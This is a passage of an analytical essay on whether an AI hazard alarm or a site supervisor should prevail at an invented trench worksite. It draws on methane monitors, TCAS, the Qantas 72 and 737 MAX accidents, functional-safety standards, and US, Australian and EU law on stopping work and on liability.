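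A rule can therefore give a system final authority without making people obey it. Suppose that crews at the invented trench followed only 38% of alarms under "the AI prevails". They would escape only 3.4 of the 9 dangers that the system detects per 1,000 shifts, and missed dangers would rise from 1.0 to 6.6. That is worse than any of the four fixed rules when people follow them. The 38% figure comes from aviation and may not apply to worksites, but an employer should measure compliance before relying on a written rule.

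Aircraft makers have responded by leaving less for the pilot to do. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* promotes functions that prevent some alerts and connect TCAS orders to the autopilot and the pilots' guidance display. Pilots are not allowed to refuse these orders. 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* describes technology on Airbus A380 and A350 jets that flies the required climb or descent without any pilot action. Airbus adopted the technology partly because it worried that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly.

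### Methane monitors in coal mines

US coal mines have long used automatic shutdowns. Methane escapes as miners cut coal, and can explode once it makes up about 5% of the air. Under the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 30.75.342 Methane monitors*, a monitor mounted on a machine must give a warning at 1.0% methane and shut the machine down at 2.0%. The operator cannot choose to keep cutting, even if the reading looks wrong or the shift is nearly over.

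The monitor must also shut the machine down if the monitor itself isn't working properly, whereas a failed sensor at a trench might leave the screen clear of warnings.

How methane monitors are installed and maintained matters as much as the rule that lets them cut power. NIOSH, the US institute for research on workplace safety, explains that the monitors stay permanently on the machine and take continuous readings as close to the coal face as practicable. MSHA, the federal mine safety agency, includes a power-shutoff component in its definition of a methane monitoring system, so an alarm alone would not qualify. MSHA's *Maintaining Methane Monitors in Permissible and Proper Operating Condition for Mining Equipment* reminds mine operators of their duty to keep the monitors in proper condition. Without maintenance, a monitor may fail to cut the power when it should.

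People must act well before the automatic shutdown at 2.0% methane. When methane in a working place reaches 1.0%, eCFR's *§ 75.323 Actions for excessive methane* requires them to switch off electrical equipment in the affected area, adjust the ventilation at once and do no other work until the level falls. At 1.5%, everyone must leave except a limited group specified by law, and someone must disconnect the power at its source. The automatic shutdown is a backstop in case people haven't acted or the gas rises too quickly.

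The monitor can also only stop the machine; a low reading does not require anyone to keep cutting. The duties at 1.0% and 1.5% depend on how much methane is present, regardless of which instrument detects it. If a correct hand-held test shows 1.2% while the machine's monitor shows 0.8%, which corresponds to disagreement B, the rule requires work to stop.

When the power is cut at 1.0%, the rule also lets people leave on monitoring systems designed not to ignite gas, so they can keep measuring whether the ventilation is working.

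### When automatic authority caused the injuries

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising off Western Australia when its flight-control computers twice pushed the nose down. The movements injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew. In its 2011 final report, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the movements to false readings of the angle at which the wing meets the air.

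The computers use that angle to prevent a stall, in which the wing loses lift. One of three units supplying flight data had begun sending brief false spikes. The computers filtered out most of them, but couldn't handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart and reacted as if the aircraft were close to stalling. The captain pulled back on his control stick, but the aircraft didn't respond at first.

A methane monitor can also give a false reading, but shutting down a mining machine by mistake halts production, while pushing an airliner's nose down by mistake can throw people against the ceiling. An aircraft in flight can't be made safe by switching it off. The methane rule also specifies a response to a faulty monitor, whereas the aircraft's computers kept accepting data from the faulty unit. The crew had good reason to think that the aircraft wasn't stalling, but in the first moments they had no way to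 act on that knowledge.

The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this flaw had pushed an aircraft's nose down, so lack of experience with the system doesn't explain the accident. A rare combination of conditions can stay hidden for that long. The protection may have prevented stalls on other flights, so one failure in that time doesn't prove it was a bad idea. Because engineers had written the faulty step explicitly, investigators could identify it and Airbus could redesign it.

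The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and involved an automatic function that pushed the nose down in response to false readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. It used one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. Pilots kept formal authority because they could switch it off, but they first had to work out what was wrong while the function kept pushing the nose down.

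### Conditions for binding automatic action

These cases suggest five conditions for allowing an automatic action that people on site may not countermand at that moment.

**Too little time for human judgement.** A supervisor's inspection has value only if the danger waits for it. Suppose, as in the earlier trench calculation, that the supervisor dismisses a share *f* of false alarms and a share *t* of true ones, and that a missed danger is as bad as *K* false stops. Let *d* be the share of a missed danger's expected harm that falls during the inspection, with the crew still in the trench. With 11 false alarms for every true one, binding action does less harm if

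*t* + (1 − *t*)*d* > 11*f*/*K*.

If *K* is 520, *f* is 0.95 and *t* is 0.01, the threshold for *d* is about 1%. That is roughly five minutes of an eight-hour shift if the risk is evenly spread, and less if the risk is highest just after an alarm. So even a very good supervisor shouldn't keep the crew in the trench during an inspection. The advantage of binding action disappears if the crew can wait somewhere safe.

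Methane monitors and the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS each deal with a narrow danger that instruments can measure, and neither has to decide whether a job as a whole is safe. A methane monitor measures a single quantity with a known link to explosions. TCAS estimates distance, closing speed and height from signals that other aircraft send, and its orders concern only vertical movement.

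Reliability tests have to check whether the system acts when it shouldn't and whether it fails to act when it should, using both normal and faulty inputs. The A330 case shows that a long record of safe use can't replace an analysis of what happens when a sensor gives wrong data.

**The default action should be safe.** The employer has to ask what the action does when the alarm is false, because the answer affects how strict the other conditions need to be. The employer can accept more false alarms if the action is a brief, harmless stop than if it is a manoeuvre that could itself injure people.

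The TCAS rule provides a model for a stated exception, because it lets pilots refuse an order that would endanger the aircraft but not one they merely doubt. Shipping and nuclear power also have written emergency exceptions. Where there is no time to use an exception, designers have to build it into the system, as they do by ranking ground warnings above TCAS.

### Whether a learned system can meet them

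If a learned system forecasts a trench collapse twenty minutes ahead, a person has time to clear the trench and inspect it, which weakens the case for giving the system final authority. The case for removing human discretion is strongest when the warning comes late, but by then a simple sensor may already detect the movement.

The next two conditions are harder to meet. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, finds that current AI applications generally lack a specification of how they should behave. Their reasoning is also opaque, which makes hazard analysis very difficult. A tester can check whether a methane monitor trips at 2.0%, but no equivalent number defines an AI system's correct output for every combination of soil, water, shoring and camera angle.

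Adelard warns that testing has limits. A model may behave well on every tested case and badly on one that falls between them. Systems that keep learning during use are even harder to prove safe, because the developer would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases and largely assumes systems that finish learning before deployment. An employer could apply the same limit to a system used at a trench, and test each update as a new system.

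It is also hard to show by testing that a system is reliable enough. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly), sets grades of reliability. Protection that acts only occasionally must fail fewer than 1 in 10 times it is needed to meet the lowest grade, and fewer than 1 in 100 to meet the next. The hypothetical trench system misses 1 danger in 10, so it falls just short of the lowest grade. To show with 95% confidence that a better system met the 1-in-100 limit, a tester would need it to catch about 299 real dangers without a miss. At 10 dangers per 1,000 shifts, that would take almost 30,000 shifts. Staged tests could replace real dangers only if they resemble real collapses.

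Standards bodies have started to address the gap. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technologies into three groups: those that can fully comply with existing functional-safety standards, those that need additional methods to make up for what the standards can't cover, and those for which no adequate methods are yet known. The report is guidance and doesn't certify any product. A complicated neural network that predicts wall collapse would be hard to place in the first group.

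In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) discusses emerging standards, including a follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which has an annex on qualifying AI tools. He is concerned that engineers who use such tools to analyse hazards may spend their effort checking the hazards the AI lists and overlook those it omits. His model of this effect is theoretical, and he estimates some of its values himself.

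The problem matters for the fourth and fifth conditions because an employer needs to know what could go wrong with an automatic action before calling it safe or writing its exceptions. Siddique points out that nobody can verify before deployment that a hazard analysis is complete. In one arrangement he describes, people and the AI analyse the hazards separately and then combine their findings. This would be a sensible precaution for anyone deciding what a trench alarm may switch off.

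An automatic system can have a safe default action whether or not it learns, but failures are harder to detect in one that does. A methane monitor can cut the power when it detects its own malfunction. A learned model can be wrong without malfunctioning, so a fault check may never trigger the safe action. Adelard recommends first assessing the whole system around the AI, including the people and equipment, and discusses separate monitors that limit what the AI can do.

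It also expects that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who recognise when an AI system is behaving abnormally and counteract it. Giving the system binding authority would take away that power when they might need it. Regulators haven't settled the matter. The UK, Canadian and US nuclear regulators jointly published considerations for AI in 2024, but Adelard describes regulation as still emerging. It also notes that many proposed uses of AI in the nuclear industry are in design and maintenance, where people may find it easier to check the output.

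### Whether the trench system would qualify

An employer can give different levels of authority to the trench system's risk score, which is a prediction, and to a fixed limit on the movement its sensors measure.

| Condition | Learned risk score | Fixed limit on wall movement |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to judge | Met only if its warnings come late | Met if movement at the limit can lead quickly to collapse |
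| Narrow, measurable danger | Not met, because the score is a prediction | Partly met, because the link between movement and collapse depends on the soil |
| Tested reliability | Not met in the invented example | Testable for the sensors, but the limit itself needs evidence from similar ground |
| Safe default action | Met for leaving by a clear route, but not for every power cut | The same |
| Stated exception | The employer can write one | The same |

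The fixed limit on wall movement comes closer, but it is weaker than the methane rule because methane's explosive range is much the same in every mine, while a movement of 10 millimetres may mean little in one soil and imminent collapse in another. Some walls may also fail without moving first, or move where there is no sensor. A soil engineer would have to set the limit for each site, and the system would have to tell workers to leave if it lost a sensor's signal.

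The choice of action matters just as much, because cutting all electrical power might stop a pump that keeps water out of the trench and cause the collapse the shutdown was meant to prevent. The employer should therefore limit the automatic action to sounding the siren and stopping equipment that someone has shown can stop safely in every position.

The learned score can trigger an evacuation that nobody may cancel from inside the trench, because a short evacuation does little harm. But it doesn't qualify for lasting authority, so a person should be able to reopen the trench after inspecting it. The employer would also have to reduce false alarms, or crews might start ignoring the siren.

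An exception could let the crew use another route, or wait at an agreed safe point, if the normal exit is more dangerous than staying. It shouldn't let them stay just because they doubt the alarm. Neither the score nor the fixed limit should ever have authority to keep people in the trench, since a reading may be low only because the sensors can't detect the hazard.

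## What the law already decides

Workplace safety law rules out some arrangements for who defers to whom, whatever the employer's policy says, although very little of it mentions AI. At the trench, it bears on who must make a given decision, who may refuse to work regardless of that decision, and who is liable if somebody gets hurt. These may be different parties. A pipelayer may have the right to climb out but no power to order others out, and an employer can be liable for a decision it left to a supervisor or a machine.

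### A duty the employer can't hand over

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to protect employees from recognised hazards. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026) that an employer can't delegate that duty to a technology vendor, and that using an automated tool doesn't remove it. A legal commentary in the National Law Review makes the same point, and adds that the ordinary rules apply because OSHA, the agency that enforces the Act, has issued no regulations specific to AI in safety programmes.

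Australian law is similar. Every state and territory except Victoria has based its statute on the same model law, which obliges a business to keep workers safe "so far as is reasonably practicable" and doesn't let the business transfer that duty. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, advises businesses to manage the risks of AI as they would any other hazard, in consultation with workers. It also notes that designers must disclose the hazards they have identified to the businesses that use their products. For the trench system, those should include the kinds of collapse its sensors can't detect.

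Directors and other senior officers have their own duty of due diligence. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that the business has and uses a process for receiving information about hazards and responding in time. The law firm HSF Kramer asks how an officer can verify that an AI system for detecting fatigue or hazards works as intended when traditional audits may not be able to examine it. The firm doesn't answer that question, or say how far a business may rely on its supplier's expertise.

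HSF Kramer also says the law may come to require AI. What is reasonably practicable depends partly on which controls are available, so the standard may rise as AI monitoring becomes common. After a serious shuttle car incident at a coal mine, Queensland's mining safety regulator called on the managers in charge of mine sites to evaluate further engineering controls, particularly AI or infrared cameras. The regulator did not tell them to install the cameras, but an employer who declines to buy a trench monitor should probably be able to explain why.

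Buying an AI system doesn't replace established precautions either. Mondaq's *WHS Reform And Psychosocial Risk* explains that, since 1 July 2026, businesses in New South Wales must follow any approved code of practice that applies to them or show that their alternative protects workers at least as well. A contractor who wanted to use AI warnings instead of a precaution in such a code would need evidence of equal protection, and a vendor's detection rate alone wouldn't be enough.

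### Decisions that belong to a competent person

US construction rules reserve some decisions for a "competent person", which 29 CFR 1926.32(f) defines as someone who can identify existing and predictable hazards and has authorisation to take prompt measures to eliminate them. Both are required, so a technician who reads the sensor data perfectly but can't order anyone out of the trench doesn't qualify, and neither does a foreman who wouldn't recognise a failing wall. The site supervisor is often the competent person, but running the crew doesn't automatically make them one.

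The excavation rules, in sections 1926.650 to 1926.652, give this person specific work to do:

- They must inspect the trench, the ground beside it and the protective system every day before work starts, and again as needed during the shift.
- They must inspect again after every rainstorm or other event that increases the danger.
- If they find evidence of a possible cave-in, the employer must remove the exposed workers until someone has taken the necessary precautions.
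- If the employer uses OSHA's soil classes to choose the slope or shoring, they must base the classification on at least one visual and one manual test.

An AI system can help by telling the competent person where to look and when to look again. But the rules require a person to inspect, and the National Law Review's commentary states that AI doesn't replace competent or qualified persons.

These rules largely settle disagreement B, in which the screen is clear and the supervisor wants to stop. Suppose the supervisor is the competent person and sees water seeping in at the foot of a wall. If that is evidence of a possible cave-in, the crew has to leave. A company policy that "the AI prevails" would break the rule, and so would "both must agree", because each would keep the crew in the trench. The workers must then stay out until someone has dealt with the danger, even if the system still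 shows green. A supervisor with only a strong feeling that something has changed is in a weaker legal position, because the rule refers to evidence. The feeling would still be a good reason to inspect.

The rules give much less guidance on Disagreement A. If the competent person inspects the flagged wall and finds nothing wrong, the excavation rules do not expressly require an evacuation. They do not require the crew to stay either, so an employer may lawfully adopt a stop-wins rule. It is less clear whether the alarm itself counts as evidence of a possible cave-in. A reading of 12 millimetres of wall movement would seem to count. A bare risk score from a system with eleven false alarms for every true one is weaker evidence, but a supervisor who dismissed it without looking at the wall would struggle to argue that no inspection was needed. This is an interpretation of the wording, and an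 inspector or a court might read it differently.

The National Law Review's commentary suggests that people, not AI, should make the final decision on whether to stop or restart work. This is advice to employers, and it goes further than the rules do. US law has no general ban on automatic stops, and the methane rules for coal mines require an automatic stop.

Morgan Lewis words its own advice more narrowly, recommending that supervisors and safety professionals keep ultimate authority to "stop work, modify procedures, or escalate concerns" whatever an AI system indicates. That list doesn't include keeping a crew at work despite an alarm. Elsewhere the firm recommends that people keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, which could cover both stopping work and continuing it, but its most specific wording is compatible with a rule that work stops if either the supervisor or the AI system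 calls for it.

### Who may refuse to work

Workers have a limited right to refuse dangerous work, even if the supervisor or the AI system rates it as safe. In the US, this right comes from an OSHA regulation that the Supreme Court upheld in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). The regulation protects a worker who refuses in good faith and has no reasonable alternative, if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury. There must also be too little time for OSHA to act through its usual process, and the worker must, where possible, have first asked the employer to fix the problem.

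In Australia, section 84 of Tasmania's *Work Health and Safety Act 2012* lets a worker stop or refuse to start work if they have a reasonable concern that it would expose them to a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard. The concern doesn't have to be correct, so a pipelayer who leaves a trench because of visible seepage is protected even if the wall holds.

Neither test mentions AI outputs, but an output could affect whether a fear is reasonable. An alarm would support a worker who wants to leave. The absence of an alarm might count against the worker, but how much should depend on whether the system can detect the danger in question. A worker who has seen water enter the trench can reasonably be afraid even if a sensor that doesn't measure water has raised no alarm.

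The right in section 84 lets a worker stop only their own work. Under the model law, workers can also elect a health and safety representative, who may direct members of the work group to stop. Safe Work Australia explains that the representative must have completed initial training and must first consult the business, unless the risk is too serious and immediate to wait. The representative must also tell the business about the direction. A trench crew can therefore include a representative who may lawfully order a stop, so a deference hierarchy that names only the supervisor and the AI system is incomplete.

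A worker who leaves unsafe work must stay available for alternative work that is safe and appropriate, according to *Workers right to cease or refuse unsafe work*, a page from NT WorkSafe, the Northern Territory's regulator.

In the EU, the 1989 framework directive on safety and health at work protects workers who leave a dangerous area when they face serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. It also bars employers from asking people to resume work while a serious and imminent danger remains, except in exceptional cases and for reasons the employer can substantiate. An "all clear" from the AI system might help to show that the danger has passed, but it would be of little help if someone could still see the danger, such as a wall that was still moving.

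### Bills that would protect people who override

The rights above mostly protect people who stop work. None of them clearly protects a supervisor who dismisses an alarm after a careful inspection and then faces discipline for it. Two American bills address overrides directly, but only in health care.

The *Right to Override Act*, which Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate on 9 October 2025, defines an override as a decision contrary to an AI system's output. Employers would have to let health professionals override promptly when they judged it appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. An employer could not dismiss, demote, reassign or give a poor review to a professional for a proper override. Penalties would reach $76,987 for a violation and $769,870 for each repeat violation.

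The bill also includes measures to help staff use their right to override the AI. Employers would have to train staff in how and when to override the system, and in its limitations. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers would meet every quarter to review the policy. Employers would have to review feedback on outputs that staff frequently override. They could not share override data about a named professional, apart from exceptions such as malpractice cases, but they could still review the AI's performance.

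The bill would not benefit a construction supervisor. It covers any employer of a health professional, so it might apply to a large contractor with a site nurse, but only for the nurse's clinical decisions. It went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of California's bill for a hearing on 7 April 2026, explains that employers could not retaliate against a worker who provides direct patient care for overriding an output, or for following one from technology that the employer had supplied or approved. Without protection for following outputs, workers would still take the blame for trusting a tool their employer told them to use. But that protection could also make checking feel less necessary, although the bill's statement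 of policy refers to reliance "in good faith".

The analysis describes AB 2575 at an early stage, before any fiscal committee had examined it. California's two-year legislative session has since ended, so the bill has either become law or died. It would not cover trench work in either case, but a health care employer needs to check the state's current code to find out whether it passed.

### The New South Wales law on digital work systems

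New South Wales has gone further than any other Australian state in naming AI in its general safety statute. Parliament passed the Digital Work Systems Act in February 2026, with opposition amendments to its timing and content, according to the law firm Mallesons in *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws*. The Act defines a digital work system as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform, a definition that easily covers the trench system.

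SafeWork NSW, the state regulator, describes two duties in its summary, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. New section 19(3)(c1) clarifies that a business's main duty includes ensuring, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems doesn't put workers at risk. New section 21A applies where such a system allocates work. McDonald (2026), a lawyer, writes in *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from Digital Work Systems* that section 21A requires a business to consider the risks of excessive workloads, performance metrics and surveillance, and of unlawful discrimination.

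For a safety alarm, section 19(3)(c1) is more relevant than section 21A. It would cover a supervisor leaving people beside a moving wall because the screen shows no alarm, or a power cut that stops the trench's pump. Section 21A would matter if the software also assigned crews to trenches. Neither section specifies who prevails in a disagreement.

These sections are not yet binding on businesses. The Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but according to SafeWork NSW, only the provisions on developing guidelines took effect then. The guidelines concern a new power that will let union officials with entry permits require a business's reasonable assistance in inspecting a digital work system relevant to a suspected breach. These officials can already inspect such a system, but they cannot yet demand help.

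Sources disagree about whether the two main duties have to wait for those guidelines. The law firm Holding Redlich says they don't. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* states that the remaining provisions will start on a date the government announces, at least one month after the guidelines appear, and that three stages of consultation come first. The regulator's page about the Act applies the one-month minimum specifically to the union power, which may explain the firm's reading. HSF Kramer still called the changes "impending" in July, and no start date appears to have been proclaimed by December 2026. Some commentary, such as *NSW WHS Laws* (True, 2026), wrongly tells businesses what they must do "under the new law" as if it already applied.

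The delay matters less because SafeWork NSW describes section 19(3)(c1) as clarifying an existing duty. A business that endangers workers through careless use of an AI system can already breach the current law. According to True, the maximum penalties for serious breaches of the state's safety law are $11.8 million for a company and $2.37 million plus imprisonment for an individual.

National changes are further off. Hall & Wilcox's *Model WHS Laws Best Practice Review Has Landed* (2026) reports that the review of the model laws, which Safe Work Australia published in late 2026, made 21 recommendations, including a national strategy on AI. The recommendations become law only if ministers agree and each state and territory changes its statute. Holding Redlich's *Five Key Recommendations For Work Health And Safety Laws* (2026) describes AI as an area that the authorities will monitor for opportunities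 to regulate.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal description of what a person overseeing an AI system must be able to do. These requirements apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, so the first step is to determine whether a system is in that class.

A system can fall into that class if its use is on a list, which includes monitoring and evaluating workers' performance or behaviour, and allocating tasks on the basis of behaviour or personal traits. A cab camera that records which drivers look drowsy would probably qualify, and a helmet camera that identifies who broke the rules might too. A supplier can argue that a listed system does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but that argument fails if the system profiles people. The trench system would probably fall outside this part of the list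 because its sensors monitor soil, not anyone's behaviour.

The Act as adopted in 2024 provides another route, for AI that serves as a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that EU law requires an outside body to assess. An AI system that stops an excavator might qualify this way, even though one that only shows a warning on a tablet does not. A buyer should ask the supplier to state in writing which class the product belongs to and why.

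For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the developer to design for oversight. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, for instance with a stop button. Switching off a faulty trench monitor doesn't stop work in the trench, but it leaves the crew without a warning system, so a safe state may also require the crew to leave the trench.

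Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and must keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases.

It is less clear whether Article 14 would allow a binding automatic action. A power to override "in any particular situation" seems to count against it. But the Act requires measures proportionate to the risk, and it doesn't require the overseer to be the site supervisor. If the alarm empties the trench and a trained person then decides whether to reopen it, the arrangement looks easier to defend than one in which nobody can ever reverse the system's decision.

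Employers have more time to prepare than the original Act gave them. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to the listed uses, such as monitoring workers, and the later one to AI in regulated products.

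Another duty, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. Article 4 originally required organisations to do what they could to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. In the Omnibus, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage such training. Employers should check the amended text before relying on either version. Article 26 separately requires that overseers of high-risk systems be trained.

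EU law also offers a model for protecting people who override an automated system. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, digital labour platforms, such as delivery apps, must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law, so an overseer's protection depends on the national statute. The directive doesn't cover a building contractor that isn't a platform.

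| Instrument | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US excavation rules on the competent person | Construction employers | In force |
| Right to Override Act | Employers of health professionals | A bill introduced in October 2025, which lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |
| California's AB 2575 | Health care employers and, on liability, AI developers | In committee in April 2026; check whether it became law |
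| Australian right to cease unsafe work | Workers under the model law | In force |
| New South Wales Digital Work Systems Act | Businesses in the state | Passed; main duties appear to await a start date |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December |

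### Liability for following a wrong output

Suppose the system reports no danger, the supervisor leaves the crew in place and the wall collapses. Morgan Lewis argues that when a system misses a hazard, such as a non-routine task or an unusual site condition, an employer "cannot credibly argue" that the missing alert absolved it. A low risk score is no better as a defence. The model may have downgraded a task because nobody had been hurt doing it before, even though the weather or the crew's experience had since changed. Lawyers would then ask why nobody overrode the score.

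An employer might instead blame the software, but California bars one version of that argument. According to the Assembly Committee on Health, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This is existing law, and it isn't limited to health care.

The developer might argue that a person's failure to override the system was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the link between the developer's mistake and the injury. AB 2575 would ban this defence in cases about harm from AI or clinical decision software. Defendants could still present evidence about causation and other people's share of the fault, such as evidence that a nurse ignored obvious signs, but they couldn't use the nurse's failure to escape liability altogether. This would partly address Green's concern about blame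 shifting to frontline staff.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies a similar rule to products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that somebody else's mistake contributed to the harm. The manufacturer may still be able to recover part of the money from that party.

In New South Wales, the new duties fall on the business, and officers' personal exposure comes mainly from the due diligence duty they already had. The minister responsible for work safety therefore somewhat overstated the change when saying, as McDonald reports, that managers would answer for the human impact when a business delegates tasks to an algorithm. Under the model law, supervisors who aren't officers must still take reasonable care that what they do or fail to do doesn't harm others, so a green status on a tablet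 would be a poor excuse if they could see water in the trench.

### Liability for ignoring a correct one

The opposite mistake, ignoring an alarm before the collapse, leaves better evidence because the AI system will usually have recorded the time, the reading and the response. Morgan Lewis warns that claimants could use such logs to show that the company knew about a hazard and deliberately did nothing. Where state law allows punitive damages, which punish the defendant beyond compensating the victim, the firm suggests that claims could reach tens of millions of dollars.

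In the US, such a case may be most likely to come from someone outside the employer's own staff, such as a subcontractor's pipelayer or a passer-by. Workers' compensation generally replaces an employee's right to sue their own employer for negligence, with exceptions that vary by state, but other people may face no such barrier. OSHA can impose larger penalties for wilful violations, where an employer knowingly disregards the law or is plainly indifferent to safety. A file of unanswered alarms could help to prove wilfulness.

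In the invented trench example, a supervisor who judges without inspecting dismisses about 96 alarms per 1,000 shifts, and about 94 of those dismissals are correct. After a collapse, a lawyer could present all 96 as warnings that the company ignored. The company's strongest reply would be evidence that someone had inspected the wall each time and had a reason to think it safe, so the contents of the override record matter. Here the company would have no such evidence, because nobody inspected.

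An employer may have good safety reasons to raise an alarm threshold, such as reducing false alarms so that crews stay responsive. Morgan Lewis cautions that, unless the employer recorded those reasons at the time, a claimant may call the change wilful blindness. It sees a similar risk in fitting the system on flagship projects but not on smaller ones. An employer that lets a system overwrite its logs after an accident may also be accused of spoliation, the destruction of evidence.

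These predictions come from one law firm, which sells advice on these risks. Neither Morgan Lewis nor the National Law Review's commentary cites a court decision on an employer that followed or ignored an AI safety output. The predictions are plausible because they rest on established ideas about foreseeable harm and knowledge of a hazard, but it is uncertain how much weight a judge would give an alarm that is right one time in twelve.

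If the predictions are roughly right, liability gives employers a reason to obey alarms, because a dismissed alarm can be the main evidence in a trial, while crews seldom sue over an unnecessary evacuation. That incentive probably improves safety at a trench with a clear exit. It could do harm where stopping is itself dangerous, if people obey the alarm anyway to avoid being on record as having refused.

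### What the law leaves to the employer

The employer's largest remaining choice is how to handle disagreement A. At a US trench whose supervisor is the competent person, the excavation rules rule out "the AI prevails" and "both must agree" once the supervisor has found evidence of a possible cave-in. The employer can still choose "the supervisor prevails", if a real inspection supports the supervisor's decision, or "either may stop". No statute described here specifies how many false stops are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger.

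The employer also decides much of what happens after a stop. US law keeps workers out of a trench until the danger the competent person found has been dealt with, and under the crane rule only a qualified person may clear a refused lift to restart. But when an alarm stops work and the competent person disputes the alarm, the excavation rules don't specify an inspection time, a specialist to call or whether the supervisor may reopen the trench alone.

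Outside health care and platform work, the employer also mostly decides how to treat supervisors who override the AI system. A supervisor who clears a trench because of a real danger has some legal protection from retaliation, but one who inspects a wall, dismisses a false alarm and loses a bonus for it may have none. If the company wants supervisors to use their judgement both when the system misses a danger and when it raises a false alarm, it will have to promise that protection itself, in the written rule or in their contracts.

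## What happens when no rule is written down

The law leaves most employers to decide what happens when a supervisor disputes an alarm, and some never do. The crew must still either leave or stay, so habit determines whether they follow the supervisor or the AI system, even though nobody chose those habits as a safety policy.

### The right to decide without the knowledge

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain how someone can hold formal authority (the right to decide) without real authority (effective control over decisions).

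In their economic model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates, and at least one project would do serious damage. With probability *E*, the superior learns what each project is worth, and with probability *e*, the subordinate does. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she approves the subordinate's proposal as long as their interests overlap enough, because choosing blindly might be worse. The subordinate therefore has effective authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though the superior has the right to overrule every proposal.

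The supervisor at the trench outranks the AI system. But if the supervisor inspects the walls on 30% of shifts and the system gives an output on every shift, the system in effect decides on the other 70%.

The comparison is inexact because an AI system has no interests of its own, so the interests that matter are those of whoever set its alarm threshold. Also, an ignorant superior in the model can approve nothing without causing harm, while a site supervisor who does nothing leaves people in a trench that may be unsafe.

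In the model, effective authority shifts to the subordinate under several conditions, including when the superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent. For example, a supervisor who runs ten trenches but has time to inspect only three has no first-hand findings to weigh against the AI system's assessment of the other seven.

Formal authority can also stop people from sharing what they know. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the superior's keeps quiet, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. A supervisor might likewise not report a doubt about a wall if doing so would hand the decision to a head office that sides with the AI system.

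### Where an unwritten order comes from

Software defaults settle some disagreements in advance. The vendor decides whether an unanswered alarm clears itself or stops the excavator, and an employer can install the product without noticing that choice. Updates can change the default later. Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (fact sheet, July 2026) warns that updates may inadvertently disable sensors or alarms.

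Performance targets take longer to affect who prevails. Aghion and Tirole predict that paying a subordinate for measured results increases his effective authority, partly because his superior then has less reason to check his work. A supervisor whose bonus depends on metres of pipe laid may face few questions about how the crew laid it, and has a motive to keep digging. If the target is instead to keep overrides low, the supervisor has a motive to follow the system.

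When nothing else settles the disagreement, people defer to the most senior person nearby or, fearing blame, do whatever will be easier to defend afterwards.

These habits can have the same effect as one of the four fixed rules, even if nobody adopted that rule. The table pairs each rule with a habit that would produce it, using the error rates from the invented trench example. The pairings are based on reasoning, not findings from real sites.

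| What people on site have learned | Rule it amounts to | Missed dangers per 1,000 shifts | False stops per 1,000 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head office questions every departure from the system | The AI prevails | 1.0 | 99 |
| The crew does what the supervisor says, whatever the tablet shows | The supervisor prevails | 2.0 | 49.5 |
| Stopping needs a justification and carrying on doesn't | Both must agree | 2.8 | 5.0 |
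| Nobody gets into trouble for stopping | Either may stop | 0.2 | 143.6 |

A site under deadline pressure will probably drift towards requiring a justification only for stopping work. This habit misses 14 times as many dangers as the stop-wins rule, and few employers would approve it as a written policy. But it would cause only five false stops in 1,000 shifts, so the site would look well run until a wall collapsed.

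### Two nurses and two sepsis alerts

Hospitals have used AI alerts for long enough to produce disputes about them. The two below each rest on a single nurse's account.

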